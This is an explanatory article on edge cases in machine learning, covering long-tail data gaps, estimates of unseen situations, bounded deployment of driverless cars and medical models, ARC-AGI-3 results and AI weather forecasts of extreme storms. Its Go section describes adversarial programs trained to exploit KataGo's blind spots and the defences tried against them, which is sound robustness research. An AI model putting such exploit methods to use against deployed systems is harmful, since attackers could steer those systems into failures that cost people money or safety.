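# Edge cases in machine learning: when rare situations block deployment and when they do not

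## What an edge case is and why learned systems fail on it

In machine learning, an edge case is a situation that is under-represented in a system's training data or missing from it. Programmers supply examples, such as recorded drives, labelled X-rays or pages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes out the rules it follows. The system tends to work well in situations that resemble many of the examples and less reliably in others. The resulting failures affect driverless cars, medical image readers, chatbots and weather models. People disagree about whether these failures make learned systems unfit for serious use in general or only for uses where there is no limit on what can come up.

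### The definition

This use of the term follows Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, and his earlier writing emphasized rarity. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defined an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. The 2026 definition no longer depends on how rare a situation seems to people. When a robotaxi does something embarrassing, its defenders tend to call the situation a rare edge case, and its critics reply that the same thing has happened to them. Koopman argues that neither opinion matters, because even a common situation is an edge case if the training data lacked it. Heavy winter coats are an edge case for a car whose developers collected data only in summer, and high-visibility vests are an edge case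 if the data collection avoided roadworks. Koopman's team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently for that reason.

Koopman goes further, holding that any mistake by an autonomous vehicle is an edge case by definition, unless an equipment defect caused it. This definition is too broad. A system can also make mistakes in situations that are common in its training data, because the labels were wrong or the training objective rewarded the wrong thing. If those mistakes count as edge cases too, we can't use the term to distinguish and count the mistakes that come from gaps in the data.

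Edge cases arise in three ways. The simplest is a condition that the developers never sampled. If they recorded driving only on sunny days, the car has no examples of how rain changes the camera images and the grip of the tyres. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. They need not be extreme. If the data covers dry roads and wet roads, a flooded road lies far outside both groups, but a damp one falls between them, and Koopman notes that a system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), a post on his blog, describes a test car in Australia that misjudged the distance of kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground.

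Developers can also sample the right environment and still miss an event because it is rare. Koopman illustrates this with a lottery: a million Powerball tickets are a fair sample of the game, but at odds of 1 in 292,201,338 per ticket, the chance that they include a jackpot is only about one in 290. Severe crashes, the events that matter most, are also rare per mile.

The remaining source is a new combination of familiar things. Any good driving data set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop-sign pole may be about to cross, so the car should stop, wait and then go. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

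The number of possible combinations grows faster than any data set can. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, charted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images. Most pairs never occur, and plausible ones such as "melted apple" are rare or absent.

### What training does with a rare case

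Most current systems are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeats one cycle. The algorithm runs an example through the network, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output was) and shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Over many cycles this minimises the average loss, in which each type of situation counts in proportion to its frequency:

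average loss = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × loss on it)

Suppose a situation makes up one example in a million and the network gets it wrong every time, at a loss of 1. Fixing the failure completely lowers the average loss by 0.000001. Reducing the loss on each ordinary example by 0.00001 lowers the average about ten times as much. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an essay from the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing the traffic. A car could fail on that scene every time and still have an average time between failures that looks acceptable.

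Rare cases can also have little influence on how a medical model is trained. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) describes a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. The hospital's AI early-warning system never raised an alert. It had been trained mostly on lung failure from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and it relied on signs such as positive cultures, but her blood cultures were sterile. Azhir and colleagues put the influence of rare cases on the model's parameters at no more than π/(1 − π) times that of common ones, where π is the share of rare cases. If one patient in a thousand is a rare case, that limit is about a thousandth.

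The bound holds only while a rare case produces no larger a gradient than a common one. Late in training, the network already gets the common cases nearly right, so their gradients are small, and a large network can go on to fit even one-off examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that it must fit them when the data is long-tailed, because some subgroups appear exactly once and a learner that ignores lone examples risks missing the subgroups they represent. A network can therefore learn a rare case that appears in its training data, but it may have to memorize the example.

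Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, work out that price for a simplified network. Driving often allows several correct actions, and a recording shows only the one that the driver took. Even a network that has mastered ordinary driving keeps receiving small contradictory corrections, towards the left lane after one recording and towards the right after the next. Over T training steps, a rare case of probability p appears about pT times, and each appearance pushes the relevant parameter the same way. The contradictory corrections mostly cancel, but like a random walk they leave a residue, which grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. Dividing the one by the other gives

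signal-to-noise ratio ≈ p√(Td)

which reaches 1 only when T is about 1/(dp²). A case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, had derived a related result. If only a share ρ of the data carries information about safety, a training signal computed from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one computed from the informative part alone. If one example in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large. Both derivations simplify heavily. The Mobileye network has a single hidden layer, and a coin toss decides the labels of its common examples. Liu and Feng assume that the size of the corrections does not depend on whether an event is rare, which they say fits the start of training best.

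### Outputs where there are no data

A situation missing from the training data, such as snow, does not contribute to the average training loss. Many parameter settings fit the training examples equally well but produce different outputs on other inputs, and nothing in the training procedure favours a setting that handles snow correctly.

A classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, can rise as an input moves far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a common family of networks built with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and behaves as a linear function within each. An input that grows steadily in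 a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the score of each possible answer changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the leading answer and the others almost always widens without limit. The standard conversion of scores into probabilities turns that gap into a confidence approaching 100 per cent. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values have a fixed range.

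In practice, outputs on unfamiliar inputs are often more predictable. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) examined eight data sets and found that as inputs grew more unfamiliar, the outputs often drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. This is easier to plan around than an arbitrary answer, and the paper shows how designers can use it to make decisions more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. But the constant is still a guess fitted to the average case, so it may not suit a rare one like the fallen motorcyclist.

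A model's confidence can still be badly wrong on real photographs. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small models 100 pictures of food, with four possible labels for each, and degraded the pictures in six ways. One of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, got 99 per cent right on clean pictures but 22 per cent in severe darkness, about the same as guessing. Its stated confidence in the dark averaged 87 per cent, and that average stayed between 87 and 90 per cent across all conditions. Under milder damage, the probabilities inside the network were a much better guide and separated right answers from wrong ones well, but in severe darkness they also fell to roughly chance. The study is weak evidence about larger systems because it tested only two models, of about two billion parameters each, on one set of pictures. Ferdous recommends checking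 image quality before the model runs, which is a simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### The long tail

Each edge case is rare and may be negligible by itself, but there are so many kinds that together they are common enough to matter. Collectively, they are called the long tail.

A driverless car in one city might face ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, while a car in another city faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per ten billion miles. Both cars would meet a surprise every 100,000 miles on average, so nobody could tell the cities apart by counting failures. If engineers fixed ten kinds in each city, they would solve the problem in the first but reduce the failure rate in the second by only 0.01 per cent, because 99,990 kinds would remain.

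Koopman made this argument in 2018, under the name "heavy tail". In a position paper that he summarised in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that with such a distribution, driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on might not work. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), his slides for a NASA workshop that October, he assumed a car with one unsafe surprise per million miles and a test of a billion miles, which he equated with about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the test car meets every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the test reveals about 1 per cent of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

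Which case real roads resemble is an empirical question. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, but by 2026 he was treating a heavy tail as the expected case. Unusual scenes make up a very small part of driving logs. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of recent logs from the driverless-taxi company Waymo for scenes such as tangled intersections, debris and animals on the road. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers rejected about 70 per cent of those. Such filters mostly find the kinds of scene that someone has already thought of, so the figure measures the known part of the tail.

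### Estimating what is still unseen

A developer can estimate how much remains unseen without seeing it. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this n times. The chance that the next ball has a new colour is the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only two counts:

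missing mass ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

If a fleet of cars has logged a million observations, and 20,000 kinds of situation appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 2 per cent.

If we remove one observation from the million, its kind will be missing from the other 999,999 only if that kind occurred exactly once. This is true of 20,000 of the observations. The next observation should behave much like those already collected, so it should have about a 2% chance of being a new kind.

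The formula distinguishes Koopman's two cases when applied only to surprises. In both cases, a billion test miles produce about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs about ten times and almost none occurs exactly once, so the estimated share of future surprises that will be of a new kind is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind observed, and the estimate is 99 per cent.

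According to Lee and Böhme, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With a million observations, the error is on the order of a tenth of a percentage point, which is small compared with 2 per cent but far too large to certify a one-in-a-million risk. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable for every possible distribution, so the user has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind, and a finer classification yields more kinds seen only once. Most importantly, the method requires future observations to come from the same conditions as past ones. If every kind in a summer data set appears at least twice, the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the first snow will be a new kind of observation.

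### Why more data brings diminishing returns

Common kinds of surprise tend to appear first, so each new kind takes more miles to find than the last. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a companion formula, by Good and Toulmin, for the number of new kinds that further sampling should reveal. In Koopman's heavy-tailed case, ten billion test miles would reveal about 9.5 per cent of the kinds and raise the distance between surprises to only about 1.1 million miles. Halving the number of surprises would take about 69 billion miles, even if one sighting were enough to fix each kind permanently. *Coverage Driven Metrics* concludes that when test cars go a million miles without a new surprise, further miles are no longer worth driving, although many surprises may remain.

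As the dataset grows, learning slows down along with the discovery of new cases. In many systems the error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take α = 0.1 from language models and calculate that cutting the error a hundredfold would then require 10²⁰ times as much data. In their simplified network, if the frequency of the i-th most common case falls off as 1/i^β, then α = (β − 1)/(2β), which is 0.25 for β = 2 and 0.1 for the heavier tail of β = 1.25. Applying an exponent from language models to driving is a guess, and the calculation assumes the developer keeps collecting the same mixture of data.

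Changing the mix of training data works better than adding more of the same. Uselis and colleagues trained networks on images in which they controlled how pairs of attributes, such as colour and shape, were combined. The networks improved on unseen combinations when the training images covered more varied combinations, but not when there were more images of the same ones. They also proved that if a network represents a combination as the sum of its parts, two combinations per attribute value are enough for it to get all the others right. Large pretrained models scored above chance but well short of that ideal.

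In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) tested driving planners, the software that chooses a car's path, in 2,201 simulated work zones from 17 American cities. They gave the planners the true positions of the objects in each recorded scene. Learned planners trained on a million ordinary scenarios scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, compared with 53 for a planner built on hand-written rules and 57.5 for a hybrid. Removing all moving traffic changed the scores little, so the unusual lane layouts were the main difficulty. Training the weakest planner on work zones from a single city raised its score across all 17 cities, and adding more cities raised it further, but only to about 24.

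Developers can therefore search their logs for rare cases, or generate them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a Mobileye tool that names a class of failure in words, retrieves or synthesises many variations of it and feeds them back into training. Their essay gives no measurements of how much the tool lowers the failure rate. They call the tail huge but enumerable, whereas Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes and expects generated data to help but not to be enough. He thinks the relevant question is whether developers can catch enough of them that people are willing to live with the risk from the rest. In 2026 he judged that robotaxis had not reached that point and that reaching it was "easily a decade away".

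## The argument that only unrestricted systems are defeated

Koopman's doubts concern robotaxis, but other writers have concluded from the same kind of failure that machine learning is the wrong technology for work in which mistakes matter. One reply is that edge cases defeat only unrestricted systems, which are expected to handle every situation that can arise in their field. A bounded deployment limits where the system works, which cases it decides or how much harm its mistakes can do, so it may be acceptable even if the system would fail elsewhere.

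### The pessimistic position

In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, published in August 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called edge cases a serious and unsolved problem. A California regulator had shortly before allowed Cruise and Waymo to run driverless cars throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, one car had got stuck in concrete and ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre.

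Marcus repeated an explanation he gave in a 2016 interview. A person who knows little about parades can see a crowd in the road, work out what is going on and wait. A learned system relies on what it has memorized, so it does well in clear weather in Palo Alto and worse wherever the road looks different from those in its data. He conceded in 2023 that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but he thought new surprises would keep coming because nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. He expected the same trouble in medicine, home robots and "mission-critical" uses generally, and wanted researchers to look for other methods.

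In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks contrasts closed worlds with open ones. Chess is closed, since no unexpected piece can appear on the board, and computers mastered it by searching further ahead. Roads are an open world, where blizzards, tumbleweeds, sheets of styrofoam and countless other things can appear. Human drivers deal with these using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. Brooks argues that unless a machine has such general abilities, its developers must train it for each rare event separately, which takes decades. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, he had predicted in 2017 that such events would delay fully driverless cars for a very long time, though he expected the cars to come eventually.

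*The Economist* took a similar line in a June 2020 report on the limits of AI. Tim Cross wrote in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* that machine learning could excel at "well-bounded tasks" but get things very wrong when the input was unexpected. He thought self-driving cars "may never arrive at all". A companion article, *Road block*, described the closure of Starsky Robotics, a self-driving lorry company whose founder blamed its failure mainly on the technology. Driverless taxis have since arrived, but with limits on where and how they operate.

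These writers accept some uses of learned systems. Cross lists fraud prevention and birdsong classification among the uses that already worked. Marcus, who wrote his essay aboard a Boeing 747, was content to let its autopilot fly most of the way because there was also a human crew.

### The reply

Brooks also gives the clearest published version of the reply, writing that "we need to put boxes around our AI systems" and control where people apply them. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he adds that just about every successful deployment either has a person somewhere in the loop or would do very little harm if it failed.

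The full argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An open field produces more kinds of situation than any data set contains.
2. A learned system is unreliable in kinds of situation that its data lacked.
3. A system that must handle everything in an open field will therefore fail somewhere.
4. A bounded system need not handle everything. Its operators can keep some situations away from it, pass others to a person, or arrange for its mistakes to cost little.
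5. Edge cases therefore rule out a bounded system only if the remaining failures do more harm than people will accept.

Marcus and Brooks both argue for something close to steps 1 to 3. The conclusion is modest because it does not show that any particular bounded system is good enough. Showing that still requires finding out how much harm remains.

The argument also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that edge cases defeat every unrestricted system. Step 3 establishes that such a system will fail somewhere, but not that it will fail often. Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen, and some crash, yet governments license them. Edge cases rule out an unrestricted system only if people will tolerate no failures, or if nobody can show that failures are rare enough. The second is the more realistic obstacle, because an unrestricted system has to work in new places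 and conditions, where its past failure rate may not hold.

### Four ways to bound a system

The simplest way to restrict a system is to exclude situations before the system meets them. In an interview published by Econlib, Brooks recalled a news story announcing that driverless cars had reached Tokyo. The story was about a taxi that made four round trips a day on the same route, with a person in the driver's seat just in case. A fixed route excludes most surprises, but it makes a taxi much less useful. Exclusion works best for conditions that someone can check in advance, such as the location, the season or the weather forecast. It does not help much when a road worker with a stop sign walks out on a street where the car is allowed to drive.

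Operators can instead let the system encounter unfamiliar cases, as long as it detects them and hands them to a person. This approach, called abstention, needs a fallback for the time before the person takes charge. It also needs staff, who may cost more than the automation saves. Brooks gives the example of a large online seller's shops, where customers picked up goods and left without passing a checkout. People in India spent an hour or more on each customer, watching and rewatching videos to see what had gone into the basket. He also reports that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes.

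A third approach is to limit the harm a failure can do. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Its designers expected nothing worse than a missed patch of floor or a dustball left behind, and an owner can pick up a stuck Roomba by its handle. A search engine is similar because it offers a list of results and the user ignores the bad ones. Also in 2002, iRobot began sending robots to Afghanistan, and then to Iraq, to help troops disable improvised bombs. A failure there could kill someone, so the company kept a human in the loop.

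Some failures will have significant consequences and be undetectable. Operators may still accept them if they know the failure rate and it is low enough. Brooks's two conditions for success do not cover this case, which is the most demanding of the four because it depends on a measurement. The measured rate is valid only for the operating conditions in which it was measured, so operators who rely on it usually have to exclude other conditions as well.

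### How much harm remains

Suppose that a system meets one new kind of situation in every 10,000 tasks. It detects 90 per cent of these and hands them over safely. Of the ones it misses, 5 per cent lead to harm. The chance of harm per task is then

1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000

or one harm per two million tasks. A tenfold error in any of the three factors changes the answer tenfold, but some of the factors are easier to check than others.

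Operators can use the Good-Turing method to estimate from their logs how often new situations arise, provided that conditions stay the same. They can estimate what share of missed situations lead to harm by staging such situations in a simulator or on a test track, and they can reduce that share, for example by making a vehicle slower.

The share of new situations that the system detects is the hardest to know, because operators see the alarms but not the misses. In a million tasks, the system in the example meets 100 new situations, raises 90 alarms and misses 10. If it had met 190 and missed 100, the operators would have seen the same 90 alarms, but the detection rate would have been 47 per cent and the harm ten times as frequent, at one per 200,000 tasks.

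Checking ordinary-looking tasks by hand is slow. If there are ten misses in a million tasks, a reviewer will check about 100,000 tasks on average to find one. Testers can give the system unfamiliar cases and count the alarms, but they can only test the kinds of cases they have thought of.

The alternative is to ignore the separate factors and count harms. If no harm occurs in n independent tasks, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in two million therefore takes about six million tasks without harm. An online service might complete that many quickly, but a hospital network that reads 100,000 scans a year would need about 60 years.

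### Recognising the boundary

One objection to the reply is that a system has to recognise which cases it can't handle, and this may be as hard as the original task. A detector trained on examples to do this has its own edge cases. A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide, as it was with Ferdous's darkened photographs.

However, separate checks can sometimes detect when a system is outside the conditions it is meant for. A map can keep a car inside a permitted area, a weather service can keep it off the road in snow, and a brightness measurement can stop a dark photograph from reaching the model. These checks work even if the model is confidently wrong. They are much less useful for new combinations of familiar things, such as a stop sign in a road worker's hand.

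The objection is therefore serious for systems that rely on detecting strange cases, but it matters less when operators can exclude those cases or tolerate the mistakes. A cautious designer can also repeat the calculation assuming that the system detects none of them. In the example, if 5 per cent of missed situations still lead to harm, there is one harm per 200,000 tasks. If that rate is tolerable, the deployment does not depend on detection. Otherwise, the designer needs good evidence for the detection rate.

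### Hidden failures in a closed field

Experiments with the board game Go show that a closed field may not be safe from edge cases, contrary to what Brooks's contrast between chess and roads suggests. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The rules are fixed and nothing unexpected can come onto the board, but there are about 10^172 possible positions.

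KataGo is a Go program that far surpasses the best human players. It learned through self-play, training on the results of games against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

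The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to end the game by passing when the score favoured the attacker. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 new games.

Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. When KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, the attacker won 97 per cent of games. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

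Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won against KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. Self-play had probably produced few of these positions, since it does little to encourage strategies that would fail against a competent opponent. If so, the ring positions were edge cases, even though an amateur can understand them.

For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. An operator who relied on that estimate to decide when to call for help would have called too late. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games, then used the same strategy without a computer's help and won more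 than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

A failure rate measured in normal use is therefore a poor guide to how often a system will fail when someone can choose its inputs. Ring positions may be very rare between ordinary players, but an opponent who knows about them can aim for one in every game. Accepting a known failure rate is reasonable when the weather causes the rare situations, but much riskier when a fraudster or a hacker can cause them.

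KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness with more varied training. From December 2022, a small share of self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, started from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, taking none of 50 games against one of the new versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, it used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 search steps.

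Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. Further training raised the attacker's win rate against the retrained KataGo from zero to 92 per cent. A new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Another attacker, without using rings, induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

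The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. The final defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker in the series beat it in up to 90 per cent of games, and in 42 per cent when the defender searched 65,536 steps. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks much harder.

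The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes a board mainly through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program reached professional strength but lost 78 per cent of games to an attacker trained against it. The result makes it less likely that the original type of network caused the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause.

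The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended fields.

The Go results show that limiting the field is not enough by itself. They do not refute the reply, because step 5 allows for failures inside the boundary. KataGo remains a useful training partner because a lost game does almost no harm, but a similar flaw would matter a great deal in a closed field where a mistake could ruin or kill someone.

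### Systems that work out what is new

The remaining objection concerns step 2. If systems can reason through unfamiliar situations, gaps in their training data matter less and the systems have less need for boundaries. Brooks's argument allows for this, since he says developers must train for every rare event unless the system has general abilities.

At least one test now provides strong evidence of such abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The designers avoided making games that resembled existing video games or each other. As one check, they considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both at no more than half the length of two separate programs.

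People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 per cent. The scoring heavily penalises extra actions, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 100, the model gets 1 per cent for that level, because the formula squares the ratio. But the low scores also reflected real difficulty with new games. Using instructions and tools that researchers had built by hand for one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The foundation concluded at the time that AI reasoning was still tied to what a model knew about a field.

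Scores then rose quickly. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official setup and 38.3 per cent with two settings changed. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The changed settings kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of a long session.

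In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent on an adapted setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one. Mowshowitz (2026) covers these results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

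The gap between the two setups shows how much a model's handling of novelty depends on what it can remember, but it is not a good reason to dismiss the higher score. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers such settings fair if their developers did not design them for the test and every customer can use them.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that learned systems can only match new situations with memorized ones, but weaker evidence about how such systems would perform outside games. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says that they lack the open-endedness of the real world. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. Nothing changes while the model thinks, and a bad move only lowers the score. A self-driving car that encounters unfamiliar roadworks has to act within seconds, without a practice level,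 and a mistake may injure someone.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model appeared to be a real advance. He said the key question was how robust its new ability was, and he expected many problems in open-ended tasks. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but could also struggle to work out what a user wanted, so he considered it most useful for tasks that do not require that kind of judgement.

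Better reasoning would reduce the harm in the earlier calculation. If a system could safely resolve nine-tenths of the missed situations that now lead to harm, the rate of harm would fall from one per two million tasks to one per 20 million. But a score on puzzles cannot establish that the system would safely resolve that share in a hospital or on a road, and confirming the new rate by counting harms would take about 60 million tasks with no harm.

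## Weather models: forecasting storms and heat beyond the record

Unlike games, weather forecasting lets researchers test how a model handles new situations in the real world, because they know exactly which past weather it was trained on. They can remove one kind of storm from the training data, or wait for the weather to break a record, and then compare the forecast with what happened.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

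A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the equations that govern it, step by step, on a supercomputer. The equations apply equally to weather that has never occurred, although the model must approximate processes too small for its grid. A leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs it as a single detailed forecast (HRES) and as an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.

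An AI weather model also starts from the current state of the atmosphere, but it applies patterns learned from past weather instead of solving equations. Most of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of decades of global weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. In a typical design, the network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. For a five-day forecast, it feeds its output back in until it has taken 20 steps. Forecasting this way is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than solving the equations.

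AI models now beat numerical weather models on most average scores. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies comparing the two on extreme weather. They note that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and that its successor GenCast beat the ECMWF ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320. But these scores average over all days and places, so rare weather hardly affects them.

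### Removing the strongest storms from the data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an edge case. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, to study tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Meteorologists grade these storms from Category 1 to Category 5. The lower the air pressure at the centre, measured in hectopascals (hPa), the stronger the storm.

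The researchers prepared five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full data;
- the data without any moment at which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data;
- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
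- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. The networks trained on the full data, and those trained with a random quarter of it removed, forecast this fairly well, though about a day late. Almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

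The same thing happened across the 20 storms. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would intensify for about a day, until it approached the limit of their training data, and then almost stop intensifying. If the storm was already beyond that limit, they predicted that it would weaken. None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

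Losing a quarter of the data can't explain the failure, because networks that lost a random quarter did as well as those trained on all of it. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the failure, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, the paths of Category 5 storms and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. When a devastating storm was coming, they forecast a moderate one and gave no sign that it would be worse.

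The networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better. When tested on Category 5 storms in that ocean, they always forecast intensification, and many of their predicted storms had pressures well below 970 hPa. They still did worse overall than the networks trained on the full data. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full-data networks on three of 13 storms there.

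In these experiments, the networks needed examples of storms with the same mechanism, but those examples could come from another part of the world. A network trained without strong Atlantic hurricanes could apply what it had learned from Pacific typhoons, which work in the same way. The networks trained without any strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of low-pressure storms from higher latitudes, but these did not help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

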